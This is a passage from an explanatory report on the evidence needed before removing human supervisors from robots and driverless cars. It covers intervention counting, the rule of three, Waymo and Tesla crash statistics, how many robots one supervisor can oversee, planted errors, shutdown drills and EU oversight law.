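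Suppose the robot has turned residents 10,000 times with a carer present. Two residents suffered injuries, and the carer stopped the robot 40 times. If none of the stops was necessary, the robot would have caused two injuries without the carer, or one in 5,000 turns. If every stop prevented an injury, it would have caused 42, or one in 238. The home can't tell from the injury count alone which of these rates to expect without a carer.

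The home therefore needs to record every intervention, including spoken warnings to the resident and answers from remote staff. For each one, it should note the software version, what the robot was doing and what the carer saw. It should divide the total by the number of turns, because a busier month will have more interventions. Managers shouldn't reward carers for a low count, or some will hesitate to press the button.

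Crashes that a supervisor tried and failed to prevent should be counted too. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of driverless car crashes, counted a crash as automated even if a supervisor had switched the automation off at the last moment to try to avoid it. Otherwise a company could classify its worst failures as human driving. Some interventions also cause harm that would not have happened without a supervisor. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a crash in July 2025 in which a remote operator took over a Tesla at the safety monitor's request, sped up, and drove it over the kerb into a metal fence.

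To estimate how many interventions were necessary, engineers can replay each one in simulation:

1. They reconstruct the scene from the robot's recordings, up to the moment when the supervisor acted.
2. They remove the supervisor's action and let the same software carry on.
3. They repeat the run many times with small variations, for instance in how fast a pedestrian walks.
4. They note what share of the runs ends in harm, and how serious it is.

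Adding up those shares gives the expected number of failures the supervisor prevented. Suppose 30 of the carer's 40 stops were needless, six prevented an injury in half of the runs, and four prevented one in 90% of the runs. She then prevented about 6.6 injuries. Without her, the robot would have caused about 8.6 injuries in 10,000 turns, more than four times the number in the home's accident book.

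The estimate depends on how accurate the simulation is. When a pedestrian stopped because the car braked, the simulation has to model what the pedestrian would have done if the car hadn't braked. If simulated pedestrians jump aside too readily, the car will look safer than it is. A frail person's body is probably harder to simulate than a car. Replays also can't include dangers that nobody noticed, because there was no intervention to replay.

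Waymo researchers also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one driver with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the tests in its own simulation.

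### The rule of three

A company may find that no intervention prevented serious harm and that none occurred, which gives it a record without a single serious failure. The failure rate could still be well above zero. If the robot fails with probability p in each task, independently of the others, the chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

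(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n after n tasks without a failure. Even if the operator in Tempe had never needed to intervene, her 73 trips would have been enough to rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 24.

The actual failure rate may be far below the limit. But the limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

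The rule also gives the size of trial a company needs. In the earlier example of the patient lift, a carer's supervision costs more than it saves once the lift fails less than once in 100,000 lifts. To show that the failure rate is that low, a home would need 300,000 lifts without a failure, which would take more than 20 years at 40 lifts a day. A hundred homes could do it in 75 days by pooling their records, as long as their residents and rooms were similar enough for one home's lifts to count as evidence about another's.

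Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years. After a single death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

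### Six days in a tablet factory

In June 2026, AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese maker of humanoids, broadcast its robots working for six days in the quality-inspection section of a tablet factory in Nanchang. The company reports 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99%, which implies about six failures. That figure is useful to a manager who wants to know how often someone will have to fix something, and it is much better than Xiaomi's 98%, though the tasks differ. But in its announcement, AGIBOT doesn't say how often people intervened or whether anyone was hurt.

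If no task ended in serious harm, and no intervention prevented any, the rule of three excludes only rates of serious harm above 1 in 21,600 tasks. At a million tasks a day, a rate just below that limit would mean 46 cases of serious harm a day.

A million tasks a day is plausible. LeiTech reports that four of the robots were running at the factory, whose owner, Longcheer Technology, planned to deploy nearly 1,000. If those four did all the work in the broadcast, each completed about 2,700 tasks a day. At that rate, about 370 robots would complete a million.

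Nobody should expect 46 accidents a day from robots that handle tablets. An arm too weak to break a bone can't cause certain injuries however often its software errs, and engineers can measure its force to confirm that it is that weak. As the calculation shows, six days of success provide very little evidence of safety, so people who are confident in the robots must get most of that confidence from evidence like these measurements.

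The limit could be higher still, because the tasks weren't independent trials of everything that happens in a factory. If the main danger arises when workers change shift and walk past the robots, and they did so twice a day, the trial included only 12 shift changes. Twelve shift changes without an accident rule out only accident rates above about 22% per change.

### New places, new software and rare events

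A robot's record applies only to conditions like those in which it has worked. In September 2026, Figure reported that robots running Helix 2.5, a later version of its vision-language-action model, succeeded 56% of the time in 30 unfamiliar homes. By then, reported success rates for factory robots at Xiaomi, ZhaoFeng and Longcheer were 98% or more. The tasks and companies differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of moving one robot from a factory to a home. But removing the supervisor from a household robot because of the factory figures would have been a serious mistake. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, assesses transfer to new environments and objects separately from success rates in its review of autonomous robots.

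Software updates raise a similar problem, because the company can't be sure that the old record still applies. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. By the rule of three, a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Discarding the old record after each update would be too strict, because most of the software usually stays the same, but counting every old mile in full would be too generous. A company can reduce the uncertainty by running the new version through every past intervention and crash in simulation before releasing it.

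Some dangers are so rare that a long record may contain none of them. In 2023, a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues say this crash and the one in Tempe were enough to shut down the companies' driverless programmes, but caution that such cases may not be typical.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

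The best evidence for letting robots work unsupervised comes from driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and less in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's own researchers compare the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
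|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| An airbag in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The top row represents about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

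Waymo uses the crash reports it must send to NHTSA for its own cars. For human drivers, the researchers use police records, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The researchers couldn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. They have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and the data on Waymo's website, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

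Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked the comparison by a different method. They read the reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The judgements were subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree. The researchers counted doubtful cases as reportable, which tends to raise Waymo's crash rate.

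The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though the sample there was small. The researchers warn that the results may not hold in new cities or for other companies.

They also found that 31 of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed, so fewer people were there to be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. Empty cars explain part of the fall in injuries but probably not most of it, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much.

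Another criticism, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so a new car with good automatic brakes would beat it too. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. That comparison accounts for old cars but not for distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating what happens to a city when driverless taxis replace ordinary driving, while a sober, attentive driver is a better one for judging whether the software could have avoided a particular crash.

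Philip Koopman said in Infobae that such summaries can serve as public relations and play down traffic jams and unusual cases. His criticism is fair, since the San Francisco blackout hardly shows up in crash statistics.

There is still too little evidence about deaths. Waymo has driven almost exactly the mileage that Kalra and Paddock required, but their figure assumes a fleet with no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another driver, who fled. Waymo may well have been blameless, but the comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. The company says it hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

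Waymo's results are therefore strong evidence for removing the driver from its cars on city streets like those it already serves. They don't cover freeways, where California has since barred the cars, and they don't support removing the remote staff, who were available throughout. Waymo says their help is part of why it could expand safely.

### Tesla's removal of its monitors

Tesla removed its on-board supervisors with far less public evidence. It launched a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 using about a dozen cars, each with an employee in a front seat to step in if the software failed. On 22 January 2026 it began offering rides without these safety monitors in "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* then reported that monitors were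 following the cars in other Teslas. This is a reasonable precaution for a first trial, but a company that takes it hasn't yet shown that its cars can operate without supervision.

Tesla's crash record at that point was not reassuring. Jacobs counts nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles, with a monitor in every car (*Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*). By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes since the launch (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026).

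Critics put Tesla's crash rate at about four times that of human drivers, who by one estimate crash once every 200,000 miles. The comparison is rough, because companies report small bumps that most drivers wouldn't. Teoh and colleagues judged only 22% of the incidents in their sample serious enough for a possible police report. If the same share applied to Tesla, only two of its nine crashes would count, and its rate would be about the same as the human rate. Tesla's share is probably higher, though, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in June 2025, just before these crashes.

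The recorded crash rate may also understate how often the robotaxis would crash without monitors. Boshouwers points out in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that the monitors presumably prevented some crashes. Outsiders would need a record of each intervention to estimate how many, and crash reports don't cover prevented crashes. Tesla also had NHTSA black out much of the content of these reports until the spring of 2026.

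In July, Tesla's head of AI claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" includes every crash with an injury, the rule of three excludes only rates above 7.9 per million miles. That is about twice Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes by human drivers and 38 times its benchmark for serious ones, so 380,000 miles are too few to show that the cars are very safe, even if they are.

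More recent figures are just as hard to interpret. Tesla's purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened in driverless service, at about 8 kilometres an hour or less, while both crashes with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver. Because Tesla gave the supervised cars the harder test, comparing the raw counts could wrongly suggest that the driver made the car more dangerous.

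Missing reports can also distort a company's figures. In a letter about Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires a human driver, Senator Markey's office notes that Tesla's automatic reporting system receives no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's data link. Tesla's records could therefore omit the most severe crashes.

### How long to wait

Demanding more evidence can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND model in which driverless cars that are only slightly safer than people prevent more harm if companies deploy them early than if everyone waits for much better ones. If Waymo's 82% is roughly right, each year of delay in a city leads to injuries that its cars would have prevented. But the model's result depends on the cars already being safer, which a short record can't establish. The argument for early deployment is much stronger for Waymo in Phoenix than for a company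 with a record of 380,000 miles.

A company can't observe unsupervised work without allowing some, but it can limit the damage by expanding slowly. After n clean tasks, the failure rate could still be about 3/n, so another n tasks without a supervisor could bring about three serious failures. That might be acceptable in a factory where each failure ruins a machine, but not in a hospital where each one kills a patient. If the hospital first allows only n/30 unsupervised tasks, the expected number of deaths is about 0.1 even if the failure rate is 3/n.

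### Removing the supervisor in stages

Companies can also reduce supervision one step at a time and require different evidence for each step.

| Arrangement | Evidence needed before adopting it | Events that should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the controls | Tests in simulation and on closed sites | An unexplained failure, after which testing resumes off site |
| Person watching, with a means of stopping the robot | Replayed takeovers show few harmful failures, and these develop slowly enough for a watcher to act | A failure too fast for the watcher, or of a kind nobody has seen |
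| Remote help on request | Serious failures, including those that replays predict, stay below a limit set beforehand; the robot detects trouble and can stop safely; staff can handle many requests at once | A serious injury, a major software change, new surroundings, or slow answers from remote staff |
| Periodic checks | The robot's own plans nearly always match the remote workers' answers, and a fault does little harm before the next check | A check that finds more faults than expected, or a new product or material |

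Moving a person from controlling a robot to watching it can increase the danger, even though it looks like a cautious step. In Volvo's test-track experiments, some people failed to act even though they kept their eyes on the road. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a watcher will catch every problem a driver would, and for a car at speed it may be safer to keep a person driving until the evidence supports doing without a driver.

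Waymo's crash record is the strongest published evidence for replacing an on-site supervisor with remote help, but the blackout showed that the company should also have tested its staff with hundreds of requests at once. Few robots that work off the road have comparable evidence. A hospital could collect it by letting a delivery robot travel alone on one corridor while a porter still walks with it on the others.

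No driverless taxi company has shown that it can do without remote help. A company could test this by having the software record what it would do on its own before each remote worker's answer arrives. If the software had planned to stay behind the school bus in Austin, the record would have shown that the worker's answer made things worse. Removing the supervisor is much easier to justify in a factory. An inspector who examines 300 tablets at random and finds no fault can be fairly confident that the robots spoil less than 1% of them, and a spoiled tablet doesn't need to be caught before the next check.

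Before managers reduce supervision, they should decide what results would make them restore it, because afterwards they will be tempted to explain away a bad week to keep the savings. Requests for help are a useful warning because they are far more common than injuries. If a robot normally needs help once in 1,000 tasks, three or more requests in the next 1,000 would happen by chance about one time in 12, but five or more would happen only about one time in 270. Five requests would justify sending someone to watch, even if nobody has been hurt.

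The supervisor doesn't have to return everywhere. When Waymo paused its freeway trips in May 2026 because of trouble at construction sites, it kept driving on city streets. In Phoenix, it paused freeway trips before any of its cars there had a reported incident related to freeway construction. Waymo could pause because its passengers had other routes. A care home can't stop turning its residents while engineers study a fault, so it needs carers on call from the first night the robot works alone.

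## How to keep oversight effective and robot work reversible

Before a care home lets its robots work alone, it has to know how many robots each carer can cover. A carer on call can't free a stalled robot in one room while she is lowering a resident from a hoist in another.

### How many robots one person can oversee

Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. The simplest formula for it uses the time a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level and the time each intervention takes.

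fan-out = time alone / time per intervention + 1

If a robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 20/1 + 1 = 21. The supervisor helps one robot while the other 20 work, and by the time she has helped those 20, the first one needs her again.

The formula assumes that a robot never has to wait for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones), added the waiting time to the time each intervention takes:

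fan-out = time alone / (time per intervention + waiting time) + 1

With three minutes of waiting per request, the same supervisor can oversee only 20/(1 + 3) + 1 = 6 robots.

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. The software had four versions. The simplest was a table of times, and the most automatic armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

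The drones waited mostly because nobody had noticed that they needed help. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when the person was busy with another drone. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in the formula, the estimated fan-out fell by 36% with the most automatic software and by up to 67% with the other versions. Even people using the most automatic version overlooked drones in trouble.

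To reduce people's workload, another version warned them of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, but some became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The exact percentages are unreliable because only three people used each version. The researchers also counted a delay as unnoticed whenever a drone needed help and the person was doing nothing on the screen, so they may have counted someone who was thinking as unaware.

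The upper limit given by the corrected formula may still be too high. Perkins (2025) argues in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that older fan-out models are too optimistic because their variables mix up what the robot can do with how people behave.

The waiting time also depends on how many robots the supervisor has. The table shows the result of a standard queueing calculation for robots that work alone for 20 minutes on average and need one minute of help on average, with random variation in both. The calculation assumes that she notices every request immediately.

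| Robots per supervisor | Share of her time spent helping | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28% | 17 seconds |
| 15 | 67% | 1 minute 23 seconds |
| 21 | 87% | 3 minutes 11 seconds |

If a manager trusted the first formula and gave an operator 21 robots, the wait would be roughly three minutes, which is the wait that lowers the corrected figure to six. With six robots, the wait would nearly vanish, so six is too cautious if queues are the only cause of waiting. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit here is about 15 robots.

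Fifteen robots may be too many for one supervisor in an emergency. If a blackout cuts the time each robot can work alone from 20 minutes to four, even the simple formula gives a fan-out of only five. The company then needs three times as many supervisors, or a safe way to make two thirds of the robots stop and wait.

### Which problems must reach a person

A supervisor can oversee more robots if the robots resolve more problems themselves. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes criteria for deciding which actions to leave to AI systems that write, defend and test software. Most of these also suit robots, including how much harm a wrong action could do, whether someone can undo it, whether a person has time to review it, and whether an independent check exists. Ghanem gives reversibility the most weight, because fixing a reversible error takes only time and money.

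| Problem | Robot's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A picking arm drops a bottle of shampoo | Tries again, at most three times | Little is at stake, and a scale confirms the result |
| A delivery robot finds a corridor blocked | Takes another approved route | It can turn back |
| A pharmacy robot can't tell two medicines apart | Keeps both and requests help | A wrong dose may do permanent harm, and the robot can wait |
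| Someone steps in front of a moving robot | Stops, then reports it | A person couldn't answer in time |
| A resident pushes a washing robot away | Stops and calls a carer | Someone has to judge whether she is refusing |
| A load exceeds the robot's weight limit | Leaves it and reports it | Only engineers may change the limit, after testing |

When the only question is cost, a simple rule can determine when the robot should request help. Let p be the chance that the robot's own choice is wrong, h the chance that the person's answer is wrong, L the loss from an error, and a the cost of asking. A request is worthwhile when

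(p − h) × L > a

Suppose an error costs $20, each request for help takes a minute of the supervisor's time at 50 cents a minute, and she is wrong 1% of the time. The picking arm should request help when its chance of error is above 3.5%. If an error costs $2,000, the threshold falls to about 1.03%, just above her own error rate. If the robot is wrong less often than she is, asking her makes things worse no matter how much an error costs.

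The rule works only if the robot's software estimates p accurately. Engineers can check this by collecting all the cases in which the software gave a 3% chance of error and seeing whether about 3% of them went wrong. The estimate is likely to be worst in unfamiliar situations, so engineers also need fixed rules for dangers they can foresee, such as a person within the robot's reach.

Someone should also count the problems that robots resolve by themselves. An arm with a worn gripper may need two attempts where it used to need one, yet its success rate may stay the same for weeks. If 30 robots start retrying on the same afternoon, an engineer should find out what they have in common before they all stop working.

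### What a useful request contains

Before a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, it sent its remote worker a yes-or-no question. It might have been better to ask what the bus's lights and stop arms were doing, so that the worker had to look at each, and to include a warning that a wrong answer could send the car past children.

A remote worker who receives a request needs to know:

- what the robot was doing, with a recording of the last half minute as well as a current picture;
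- what its software can't determine;
- what will happen if the worker approves, refuses or doesn't answer;
- how long the robot can wait safely;
- whether other robots nearby have sent similar requests.

The recording shows the worker how the problem arose. Reports of similar requests let the staff treat twenty stuck cars as one blocked street, instead of answering each car separately. Ghanem would also include how uncertain the machine is and what it is allowed to do.

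Many robots also send a proposed plan, which saves time if the plan is good. But a person who sees the plan first may accept it without looking properly. For a risky decision, the screen can hide the plan until she has described the scene or chosen an action herself. If she doesn't answer, the robot should stay in the safest state, and its software should never treat silence as approval.

### Planted errors and independent judgements

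Giving people more errors to find can keep them attentive. Airport security software, for example, sometimes adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a harmless bag and records whether the screener notices. A warehouse manager could similarly put wrong items in some of the boxes a worker checks. If she checks 1,000 boxes a day and the robot errs once in 10,000, she will encounter a robot error about once every ten days. Two planted errors a day would give her a reason to keep looking and show the manager how many she catches.

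The best support for this idea comes from the flight simulation in which people caught more of an automatic routine's failures when its reliability varied. Planted errors create similar variation, but that experiment lasted only a few hours, and workers may learn over months to recognise the fakes. The method also takes up checking time, and someone must remove any planted error the worker misses. Planting errors is too dangerous in a car on a public road or a lift with a resident in it, so managers would have to use a simulator in those cases.

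Planted errors can also make an inspector seem better at catching the robot's errors than she is. Suppose nine items in ten are ordinary and one is difficult. The robot errs on 1% of the ordinary items and 11% of the difficult ones, or 2% overall. The inspector misses 10% of errors on ordinary items and 60% on difficult ones. If her manager plants errors evenly across all items, the inspector misses 15% of them. But 55% of the robot's own errors are on difficult items, so she misses 37.5% of those errors.

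Ghanem proposes measuring this problem by dividing the share of the robot's own errors that the checker misses by the share of independently planted errors that she misses. Here the ratio is 37.5/15, or 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that she misses both kinds of error equally often. To calculate the ratio, the manager needs a second, thorough inspection of a sample of the robot's work, which takes time but also shows what kinds of error to plant.

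Managers can also have the inspector record her own judgement before seeing the robot's. Ghanem cites an experiment in which this kind of design reduced overreliance on AI. In the circuit-board study, the students who saw the robot's marks would have missed less than half as many unmarked defects if judging first had fully restored their attention.

An inspector who judges each item before seeing the robot's marks has to examine everything herself, including the items the robot gets right. This would have added little time in the circuit-board study, because both groups spent about as long on each board. An inspector who normally just glances at red marks might take several times as long, so she could judge first on one item in 20, chosen at random.

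### Practice, drills and reserve staff

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand, and encouraged airlines to let them do it more often when conditions were suitable. In the simulator tests by Casner and colleagues, however, pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill but had trouble navigating and recognising false instrument readings. Practice with the autopilot off may therefore miss the skills pilots most need to practise. Likewise, a warehouse worker should practise lifting boxes and also deciding which orders to fill first when the computer is down.

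People who practise will usually do worse than the robot. Suppose a worker picks 100 items an hour with a 1% error rate, and an arm picks 400 with a 0.1% error rate. In an eight-hour practice shift, she picks 800 items and makes about seven more errors than the arm would have. At $20 an error and $30 an hour in wages, the shift costs about $384. The warehouse also loses 2,400 picks if the arm stands idle. If ten workers each practised once a month, it would cost about $46,000 a year, not counting lost output.

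A warehouse can accept those extra errors to keep a fallback. In a care home, an out-of-practice carer could hurt a resident while lifting her. The carer should practise first on a dummy, then on volunteers, and lift residents only with an experienced colleague beside her. No one has established how often she needs to practise. In the 1971 pilot experiment, memory for procedures had deteriorated after four months, so once a year is probably too seldom for complicated work.

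Besides having staff practise to stay capable, a workplace can run a drill with the robots switched off to test whether it can function as a whole. A hospital could turn off its delivery robots for four hours and time how long staff take to get medicines moving again. It might find that the staff know the routes but the trolleys don't fit through the new doors. Many hospitals already run their emergency generators every month because an engine that nobody has started for years may not start in a blackout.

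Managers can limit the risk of a shutdown drill by starting with one ward on a quiet morning and keeping the robots ready to restart. But a drill on one ward can make the hospital look better prepared than it is, because porters from other wards are free to help. The hospital eventually has to switch off all the robots at once, on an ordinary day. Some deliveries will be late. If managers think the drill is too dangerous to attempt, an unplanned stoppage would be more dangerous.

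Reserve staff cost money even when the robots work, but several companies can share them. Suppose ten warehouses each have an independent 5% chance of a long stoppage in any year. The chance that two or more have one in the same year is about 9%, and even then the stoppages would seldom overlap, so one shared crew would usually be enough. But if all ten warehouses run the same software, one bad update could stop them all, and the crew could help only one. Companies that share a reserve should therefore choose partners whose robots run different software.

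A company can keep a cheaper reserve by paying former workers to return for a few practice days a year and to come when called. This works only if the job still exists in the form they learned and the equipment is still there. The reserve also shrinks as they age, so the company has to keep training a few new people.

### Stopping a robot without the network

A supervisor who stops a robot through the data network needs another way to stop it when the network is down, such as a button on the machine or a nearby switch that cuts its power. Engineers can also program the robot to stop by itself when it no longer receives a regular signal. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires this of remote-controlled mobile machines. For machinery in general, it requires that a lost network connection not create a hazard or prevent a machine from stopping once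 someone has ordered it to.

A robot that stops when it loses its signal will sometimes stop needlessly. Suppose a cart travelling at 1.5 metres a second receives a signal ten times a second, and 5% of the signals are lost at random. If it stops after two missed signals in a row, it travels only 30 centimetres before it begins to brake, but it stops needlessly about every 42 seconds. If it stops after five, it travels 75 centimetres and stops needlessly about once every four days. In a real building, interference usually blocks several signals in a row, so engineers have to measure the losses on site.

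Some machines aren't safe when they stop. A lift that stops with a resident in the air needs a hand crank and a carer who has used it. Drills should also include the stop controls and record how long staff take to reach them and how long the robots take to stop.

### Warning signs of growing dependence

Dependence can grow for years while the robots run well, so an operator has to measure it directly. The limits in this table are suggestions, and a hospital would need stricter ones than a seller of garden furniture.

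| Warning sign | How to measure it | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors catch fewer planted errors | Plant at least 20, some of them difficult, and count the share caught | The share falls from 80% to 60% |
| Supervisors never disagree with the robot | Compare their corrections with the robot's error rate from a thorough inspection | No corrections while the robot is known to err |
| Manual work takes longer to restore | Time a drill from the moment the robots stop until people provide the essential service | It takes more than half the time people can do without the service |
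| Drills lapse | Count the months since the last full drill | More than 12, or two postponements in a row |
| Requests come in bursts | Record the most requests per supervisor in any five minutes, and the longest wait | A robot waits longer than it safely can |
| Alternative suppliers disappear | Count those that could take over in time | Only one is left |

The operator shouldn't react to every small change in a supervisor's catch rate. A supervisor who normally catches 80% of planted errors has about a 3% chance of catching 12 or fewer out of 20 by chance alone, so that result deserves attention. With only five planted errors, she would catch three or fewer about a quarter of the time. At one planted error per shift, it takes four working weeks to plant the 20 needed for a reliable result.

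There can be too few supervisors at busy times even when their average workload is low. If robots send 30 requests an hour and each takes a minute to handle, one supervisor is busy half the time. But if 15 of those requests arrive within five minutes, the last robot waits about nine minutes.

Counting suppliers by name can also be misleading. Ghanem points out that two separate organisations can use the same AI model, or models trained on much the same data, and so make the same errors. If two robot makers license the same control software, the operator should count them as one supplier when planning for a software failure. The operator may still count them as two when planning for a strike at one maker's factory.

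Drill times are the most direct of these measurements. If a pharmacy can go six hours without its robots, and restoring manual deliveries took two hours in last year's drill but four in this year's, it is losing its fallback, even if the robots haven't failed once. The operator should compare each result with the first drill as well as the previous one, since a slowdown of 20 minutes a year is easy to overlook.

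### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include AI that performs safety functions in certain regulated products. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and overrule its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. That awareness may not help much by itself, since some drivers in Volvo's experiments crashed despite explicit warnings about the driving system's limits.

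These duties don't apply yet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Parliament's summary, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The amendment also exempted machinery, which includes factory and warehouse robots, from most of the Act's direct requirements. Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* instead require the European Commission to add the high-risk requirements, including those on oversight, to the Machinery Regulation. They should apply there by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may follow standards adopted under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, and the existing safety requirements for machines remain in force.

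Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the gap, using the example of an imaginary forklift that leaves no record of why its automatic brake failed to recognise a worker. It argues that standards can't replace legal duties. Among other rules, the Machinery Regulation already requires machines whose behaviour changes through learning to stay within their assigned task and area, and requires their makers to enable a record of safety decisions that lasts a year. But this record exists only to show authorities that the machine complies with the Regulation, so an injured worker has no right under that rule to see it.

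The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions notes that a correction moved the date from 14 January, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document written after the 2026 amendment still gives 20 January. The Regulation doesn't cover ordinary motor vehicles, weapons or machines built for the military or police, so it doesn't apply to driverless taxis or armed robots.

Its most specific rules on supervision concern autonomous mobile machinery, such as a cart that carries goods around a warehouse without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information from it remotely. The person may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only when she can see its movement and working area, directly or on a screen. The machine must warn her of dangers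 that need her intervention, and it must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

Three other requirements fit the evidence on inattention. The European Union tells makers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", to treat emergency stops as a backup to other protections, and to design control systems that keep the machine safe even when a remote supervisor gives it an order. A maker therefore can't justify a dangerous machine by promising that somebody will watch it.

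Article 14 and these rules on supervision require the supervisor to have a stop button and the information to know when to press it. They don't require a fallback, meaning someone who can do the robots' work once they have stopped. The Machinery Regulation could even make it more likely that many robots stop at once. If a warehouse's supervisory function runs over a single network and that network fails, every cart that depends on it must stop.

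This limit is understandable, because the Regulation covers a machine's dangers and mainly binds its maker, who doesn't decide how many porters a hospital employs. Other laws may require hospitals and power companies to plan for interruptions. But a maker can sell a delivery robot that meets every supervision rule to a hospital with no porters left. If the robot stops safely in a corridor, the hospital has no porter to deliver the medicine it was carrying.
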